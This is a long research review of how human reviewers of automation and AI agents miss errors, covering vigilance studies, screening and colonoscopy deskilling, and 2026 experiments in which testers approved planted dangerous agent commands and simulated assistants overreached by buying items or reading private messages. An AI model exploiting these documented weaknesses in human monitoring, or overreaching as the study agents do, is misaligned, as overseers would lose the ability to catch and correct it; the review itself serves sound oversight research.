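This is called the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how common the targets are, and a well-rested person can show it. As an AI agent gets safer, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining dangerous actions. A safer agent is still an improvement, because total misses fall, as the last column shows. However, they fell only about 12-fold when targets became 50 times rarer, so a risk assessment that assumed a constant miss rate would overstate the benefit.

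Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people missed more targets when targets were rare because they had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and were pressing the key too soon. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) still found the effect in a harder baggage search that allowed corrections. In their experiments, false alarms also fell as targets became rarer, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target more than a loss of ability to detect one.

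The effect also appears in expert work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing they were in a study, but reviewers in most tests also know they are being tested.

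In an earlier study, Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 observers read chest X-rays at prevalences from 2% to 28%. Prevalence had no significant effect on how well the observers ranked abnormal images above normal ones. They may still have missed a larger share of the abnormal images when disease was rare, because a stricter criterion for calling an image abnormal need not change that ranking.

A company that tests its reviewers on a set of agent actions in which half are dangerous will probably overestimate the share of dangerous actions they catch at work. Errors planted to test reviewers need to be rare enough not to make them more suspicious.

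### Automation that is usually right

In the clock test, the observer detected signals alone, whereas a reviewer of AI output usually checks work a system has already done, often alongside other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*.

Participants in a simple flight simulator had to keep a moving target centred, manage fuel, and watch an automated system that corrected engine faults. When the automation failed to correct a fault, they had to notice and fix it themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between high (about 88% of faults corrected) and low (about 56%).

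Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine system to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people who had learned that the automation was steady neglected it when other work competed for their attention, but could monitor it well when they had nothing else to do.

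These sessions were short, and the automation failed far more often than most companies would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real working conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among participants doing all three tasks, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants who only had to monitor the automated system caught it equally often in both periods.

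In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Programmers who write code while an agent requests approvals in another window face such competing tasks, and long experience may not protect them from complacency.

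"Complacency" may be the wrong word for this behaviour. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that a missed failure does not show that someone checked too little. A person with three tasks cannot watch them all at once. If one system rarely fails, the best strategy is to check it rarely, and even someone who follows that strategy perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) added that the explanation can be circular, because investigators infer complacency from the missed failure and then cite complacency as its cause.

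Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered part of this criticism by measuring checking directly. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a system that diagnosed faults, and they could look up the information needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants looked up less than full verification required, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Seeing the system fail during training led participants to check more, but still not completely. Training can therefore change how much people check, even if Parasuraman and Manzey were right that practice alone does not.

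The criticism affects how a company should respond when a reviewer misses a failure. If the reviewer looked less often than the job required, training or closer supervision might help. If the reviewer divided their attention sensibly and still missed the failure, the company has given them too much to watch.

### Does the decline appear in expert work?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement arises largely because laboratory experimenters make people do tedious tasks they would not choose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites contrary evidence of similar declines in realistic automated driving and military surveillance. Experts reading medical images more closely resemble people who review AI output, and the largest study is of them.

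Two trained readers, who may be radiologists, radiographers or breast clinicians, examine every mammogram in the English breast-screening programme. If both go through a batch in the same order, they reach its last images when both may be tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether reversing the order for the second reader would help, in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. Their randomised trial covered almost 1.2 million women and 360 readers:

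| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women called back for more tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial tested a remedy for declining accuracy, so this result alone does not show that readers stayed equally accurate within a batch. Reversing the order could not have helped if their accuracy did not decline, but it might also have failed to help if it did, for instance if both readers missed the same difficult cancers whatever the order.

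In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) analysed how the same readers' accuracy changed as they worked and found no vigilance decrement. Readers got faster and gave fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they detected. If they had only become more reluctant to flag images, they would also have detected fewer cancers, so they seem to have become slightly better at distinguishing images with cancer from those without.

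This is strong evidence about these readers in these conditions, but weaker evidence about someone who reads a hundred cases without stopping, because the median batch contained only 35 women. An earlier analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2015) suggests that session length matters. They re-examined six experiments and found that readers detected fewer abnormalities or gave fewer false alarms over sessions of 100 chest X-rays, 100 chest CT scans or 60 bone X-rays, but not over mammography sessions of 27 or 50 cases.

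Two smaller sets of figures seem to show that mammogram readers do decline. In the curve that Zhang and colleagues used in one of their simulations, "recall" falls from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Recall means the detection rate in machine learning, but in breast screening it means calling a woman back for more tests, whether or not she has cancer. A call-back rate of 78% could not come from ordinary screening, where the rate in the English trial was about 4%, but it could come from a test set with many cancers. If the figure is a call-back rate, the fall might partly reflect fewer false alarms. If it is a detection rate, it cannot show whether readers lost ability or began to require stronger signs of cancer, because the matching false-alarm rate is missing. The curve is a reasonable input for a simulation, but it is weak evidence against the English trial, which included over a million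 women.

The other figures come from Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), who studied 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. According to Mou and colleagues, specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, which means false-alarm rates of about 17% and 28%. This is the opposite of the usual vigilance decrement, in which people raise fewer alarms as time passes. The readers could have become less able to tell healthy cases from abnormal ones, or readier to call cases abnormal, and it is impossible to tell which from specificity alone. Time of day is also a poor measure of fatigue, since someone reading at 11:00 may have started at 9:00 or at 10:45.

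The English readers also had a fairly simple job. They examined the images themselves, knew what a cancer looks like, and had no AI system suggesting the answer. Their steadiness is good evidence that skilled people can stay accurate through a short batch of independent judgements. It is much weaker evidence that a programmer can stay accurate when reading an agent's description of its own actions while trying to finish another task, after the agent has been right all week.

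## Experiments with people reviewing AI advice and agents' actions

A person who reviews an AI system usually sees its answer, or its request for permission, before forming a view, unlike the mammogram readers in the English trial. Several experiments published in 2026 put people in this position and planted errors for them to catch. Some of the detection rates are very low, but a low rate isn't evidence of decline, because a reviewer who catches one error in seven at the end of a session may have done no better at the start.

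### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest of these experiments is the Anthropic test mentioned earlier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused a coding agent's permission prompts in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command did not run even if they did.

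The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The drop from 17% to 5% is steep, but it explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who encountered the command early, 83% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead, instead of 86%. Even if rest breaks restored people completely, they could have prevented only a small share of these misses, unless most of the decline happened within the first few prompts.

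Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. The testers would have stopped very few of these. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
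|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. Having a tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, the share would have risen to 90.5%. THERP's formula for two reviewers gives a dependence of about 0.62, above the level the handbook calls high. The estimate rests on only six commands, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

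Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The comparison would still be sound evidence that people got worse during the session if the vendor had picked the command's position at random and every session had been long enough to reach it. Anthropic does not say how the vendor picked the position, what determined the length of a session, or how many testers met the command after 50 prompts. If the vendor did not set the session length, testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more prompts and so made up more of the group that met the command late.

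A change in the mix of testers could produce the whole drop from 17% to 5% without anyone getting worse. Suppose careful testers always block 25% of dangerous commands and hurried testers always block 3%. If careful testers make up 64% of the early group but only 9% of the late group, the early group blocks 17% and the late group 5%. Such a large difference between the groups seems unlikely, and decades of vigilance experiments make some real decline plausible. But the size of that decline is uncertain, so a designer shouldn't treat the drop as one person's fatigue curve.

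It is also unclear whether the late testers were less able to tell which prompts to refuse or only less willing to refuse, because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose the early group refused 3% of ordinary prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse them in everyday work. Their sensitivity (d′) would be a poor 0.93. If the late group also refused 3% of ordinary prompts, its d′ would be 0.24, little better than guessing. If it refused only 0.5%, its d′ would still be 0.93, and the late testers would only have needed stronger evidence before refusing. Counting how many ordinary prompts testers refused early and late would help to distinguish these explanations.

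The test setting could have pushed the block rate either way. The testers had no files of their own at risk and may have wanted to finish the task, so they had little reason not to approve. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than they are at work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default, so a low human score suited it. Readers have only Anthropic's word that the commands were "clearly dangerous". Even so, 143 out of 1,053 is so low that these factors would have to have distorted the result greatly for the testers to count as a dependable safeguard.

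### Approving a simulated day's actions

People block far more in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people decided whether to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

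This group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Yan reports both figures, so sensitivity can be calculated, and d′ is about 1.8. A good part of the misses came from one action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions. Some of the apparent failures of oversight were therefore disagreements about what the assistant should be allowed to do.

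Yan's participants had a much easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they saw should have been refused, while each tester saw only one dangerous command. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions and didn't have to write code at the same time. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but there is some evidence that presentation matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved fewer unsafe actions when a screen spelled out an action's consequences than when a log gave the same evidence, although the sample was too small to be sure the difference was real.

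Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. In another group, a language model automatically allowed eight of the required actions, which left the participant ten decisions, seven of them about overreaching actions. Participants in this group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. But sessions lasted only about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, so participants were probably not very tired. The experiment did not test whether someone who has already answered 50 prompts would benefit from seeing fewer.

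Supervising an agent can help people avoid mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied deceptive web pages, which use tricks such as hidden terms to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, which probably made them less able to spot a problem the agent had passed by.

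### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what 36 programmers did when reviewing a coding agent's finished work. Each programmer used the agent to complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a "silent" defect that passed the automated checks, and one with a defect that made the checks fail. The order varied between programmers. They had to get the checks to pass before handing in a task, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

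Participants readily found the visible failures, as expected, because a failed check kept them from moving on to the next task. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied greatly with the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it.

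The researchers traced how far each participant got with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, and asking the agent to "check the code" might not either. To find the defect, a participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

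Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to check, but they chose better what to check and were more likely to recognise a defect when they saw evidence of it. The improvement in fixing defects remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

Practice may have helped, but participants probably also improved because the researchers showed them the results for their first three programs between rounds. One participant said that failing a task after feeling confident about all three suggested "there might be a trap", and so checked more thoroughly afterwards. Most reviewers at work don't learn within the hour which of their approvals were wrong. Four of the six programs were also defective at first, which would make most people suspicious. The improvement shows that reviewers can get better during a session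 when they learn about their misses, but it is not a reason to expect the same from people who review mostly sound work and never hear about the defects they miss.

The extra suspicion may not last long either. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Across all tasks, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before a visible failure as after one.

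### Why reviewers feel more vigilant than they are

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect. In the timetable task, where 11 of 12 participants handed in faulty code, average confidence was 4.08. After participants learned which of their first-round programs had failed, their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

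Most of these participants had done some checking, so their confidence was not simply laziness or bluster. But a check can be reassuring without being informative. For example, a program that ignores refunds and one that handles them properly both pass a test containing no refunds, and in both cases the pass feels like evidence that the program works. To discount it, the participant would have to notice that the test had no refunds, which takes much the same insight as finding the defect.

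Participants' ratings of how *thoroughly* they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, most rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings did not show which participants were more thorough than others, because people used the scale differently. A company could learn something when a reviewer reports checking less carefully than usual, but little from comparing different reviewers' ratings.

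When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, which is consistent with pausing to read and think. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those they missed, though part of that difference must be the time spent on the repair itself. A manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed could end up rewarding those who miss more defects.

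The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one, this difference disappeared on one measure and reversed on another. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. The watch showed arousal falling gradually over the session while detection rose. On this evidence, a device that treated falling arousal as a sign of inattention would have been wrong.

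Yan found a similar gap between how much control people had and how much they felt they had. A third group of participants wrote standing rules for the assistant in advance, such as "ask me before spending money". They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to review every action, mostly because they approved overreaching actions when the assistant asked. Yet they did not report feeling less in control.

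### An adviser that gets worse

These experiments did not deliberately raise or lower the AI's error rate during the session. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

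The participants heard that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had written its recommendations by hand so that they got worse in steps:

| Block of ten sounds | AI correct | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | above 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | above 50% |
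| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3% |

In the last block, the heart sound pictured on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Accuracy could have fallen from 81.5% to 58.3% without any change in the doctors. A doctor who was right 84% of the time when the AI was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong, throughout the study, would score about 81% in the first block, where the AI was usually right, and 58% in the last, where it was always wrong. The study does show that participants failed to adapt enough. In the last block, every correct answer required overruling the AI, and they agreed with it 42% of the time.

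Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because participants' unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks. This was measured in the half of participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. From the second block onwards, participants' accuracy with the AI was below this unaided level, so they would have done better to ignore it.

Judging first was meant to protect against this, but by the last block the judge-first group was right 52.1% of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the recommendation before answering. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is less certain. It is only about 1.7 times its standard error, because each group had 24 people and results varied widely between them. The experiment is good evidence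 that judging first did not help here, and weaker evidence that it did harm. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a conflicting result, that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

Participants' changing confidence may explain this. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers fell over the session, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A doctor who has just committed to an answer notices every disagreement. If she believes the AI is nearly always right, repeated disagreements look like her own mistakes, and she has more reason to accept the AI's answer the next time they disagree.

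The design leaves some uncertainty. The AI went from good to useless within 40 cases and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be slight or come and go. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so their separate effect is unknown. Participants also could not see a patient or consult other test results, either of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation.

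### Tiredness or habit

Of these experiments, Anthropic's is the only one in which people caught fewer errors as a session went on, and it cannot show why. By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester has had more time to tire and has more reason to expect prompts to be harmless. To help separate these causes, researchers could let half the testers rest for twenty minutes after 50 prompts while the others continued, then give everyone a dangerous command. Rest should help testers who were tired, as it helped Mackworth's observers, but those who had learned to expect harmless prompts would probably keep approving prompts.

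None of the experiments brought the same people back on another day, so they can't show whether complacency builds up over weeks or skill fades over years. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did follow 400 reviewers of AI-written code for up to seven months and found that they approved more over time, but they did not measure whether the code had improved. An experiment could avoid that problem by planting errors of known difficulty in the same reviewers' work every few weeks. Researchers would have to withhold the results from the reviewers between tests, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did much better after they learned what they had missed.

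## Studies of skill after automated help is removed

A reviewer who works with an automated checker can lose skill with little change in their combined results, because the checker finds most of what the reviewer misses. Suppose a doctor and a computer program both look for growths in the bowel. Alone, the doctor finds 70% of them and the program finds 80%. If they miss growths independently, together they find 94%. If the doctor's own rate drops to 50%, the pair still finds 90%, so a drop of 20 percentage points in the doctor's rate lowers the pair's rate by only 4. Researchers therefore have to test the doctor without the program to measure the full loss.

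The test given after the tool is removed must use cases similar to those in a baseline test taken before people started using the tool. A second group that never gets the tool also helps, because people improve or decline for other reasons.

The later test must be unaided, which is hard to ensure. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

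### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence on skill after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. This differs from a detection rate in signal detection theory, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. The rate falls if doctors miss more adenomas, but also if fewer patients have them.

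Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was on some days and off others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared about three months of these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software was introduced, while doctors were getting used to it.

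The 19 endoscopists performed 1,443 unaided procedures. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio was 0.53 to 0.89, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

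A change in patients or workload is more plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. If 40% of the earlier patients had adenomas and doctors found them in 71% of those patients, the adenoma detection rate would be 28.4%. If only about 32% of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would drop to 22.4% even if doctors were just as good at finding them.

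Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the odds ratio, which counts against this explanation. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could have missed a real difference. The busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on inspection times, which would have helped to test this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

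Detection was also low when the software was on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, slightly below the 28.4% from before they had any AI, though that difference could be chance. Doctors who had become less observant would probably find fewer adenomas even with AI, but so would doctors who were rushed or whose patients had fewer adenomas, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

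Much of the fall in adenoma detection came from five of the 19 endoscopists, all women. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period. The five women account for roughly two thirds of that shortfall. The software may have affected them more, or their detection rate may have been unusually high in the months before it was introduced.

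Even if the doctors did become worse at unaided colonoscopy, they may not have lost a skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and were still practising, with 648 unaided procedures in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it, which is closer to lingering complacency than to deskilling.

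In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to mark growths may put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is reasonable while the software is on, but becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills needed without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials.

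### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each aimed to do at least 100 in every phase, and together they did 5,013 during the study. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

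The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) that was 5 millimetres or larger:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 for the more experienced group (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the less experienced group (0.79 to 1.34). Neither change was statistically significant.

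The less experienced group shows why a baseline matters. Their rate dropped when the AI was removed, but not below its level in the first phase. A study that began in the second phase might have reported the drop as deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the software was removed, but found no clear evidence that it did.

Most of the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% came from a change in who did the procedures rather than from a lasting improvement. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, while two with fairly high rates did well over 100 each. The odds ratio is about 1.22 in the raw figures and 1.03 after adjusting for differences between the doctors.

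### Whether the two results conflict

The studies differ in several ways that could have produced different results:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 2,000 colonoscopies each | Six doctors with over 1,000, seven with 100 to 1,000 |
| Patients | Excluded inflammatory bowel disease | Included inflammatory bowel disease |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
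| Exposure during the unaided test | AI still in use on other days | AI removed |
| Design | Existing records, about three months on each side | Planned trial, three phases in a fixed order |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 by the more experienced group |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the more experienced group |

The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so an odds ratio of 0.8 is compatible with both. That ratio would lower a doctor's rate from about 28% to 24%. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of as much as about five percentage points, and the Polish result with a fall of as little as about two. The gap between the two estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a large lasting loss less likely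 for experienced endoscopists, but it doesn't refute the Polish finding.

The choice of outcome could matter too. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06. If the doctors were mainly missing very small growths, a study that counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more might not have detected the change.

The most important difference may be in exposure to AI. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the software is removed. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could fade in this way.

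Temporary losses would still matter to an organisation whose checker suddenly fails, because people must take over at once. The Norwegian averages could hide a brief dip. The more experienced doctors did about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so if a doctor's rate had halved for the first ten and then returned to normal, the average for the phase would have dropped only from 28.3% to 27.5%. The Polish study is closer to a sudden failure, although its doctors worked on scheduled days without AI.

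Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software and so had little reason to lose skill from having it. It did not improve their detection, and some of the endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer comparison from a single Japanese centre, which put the software in half its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, doctors continued to work both with and without it. The researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, with similar numbers of similar patients in each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

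This is evidence against a large loss, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve with experience. If a doctor would have gained five percentage points without the software and gained only two with it, the records would still show an improvement. Measuring the lost three points would require a comparison with similar doctors who never used the software.

The adenoma detection rate may also be a poor guide to the skill that matters most. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the matching missed, since the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI.

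Reviews from late 2026 have not settled the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation, and notes that it does not show a lasting loss or a loss in other specialties. Sánchez searched for other direct studies and found none, although the Norwegian trial had appeared in June.

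### Pilots and lack of practice

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than endoscopists. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what needs to happen next. Reviewing an agent's actions depends almost entirely on cognitive skills like these, so a reviewer who can still operate the tools fluently may have lost more skill than it appears.

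Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual flying in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following a set path down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a programmer with twenty years' experience can still check code unaided after leaving it to an agent for several years.

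These links are weaker evidence that automation causes a loss of skill. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, and pilots who get more practice may differ in other ways, such as the routes they fly.

Broader research on disuse supports the same concern. In a meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that skills decay when people don't use them, and that the decay is faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy than for physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found that skill retention in safety-critical jobs also depends on the initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task.

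Judging AI output is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so these findings suggest the skill would fade relatively quickly if people stopped using it, but people who review AI output are still using it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day gets plenty of practice at reading code and deciding whether to accept it, but much less at writing and repairing it. The research on disuse therefore applies directly to writing and repairing code, and it applies to reviewing only if people need to keep doing the work themselves to judge it well.

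### Learning to program with AI help

Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI help affects how well people learn a new skill. Their 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

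The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17.) The difference in scores was about three quarters of a standard deviation and was statistically significant. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, but their group still learned more.

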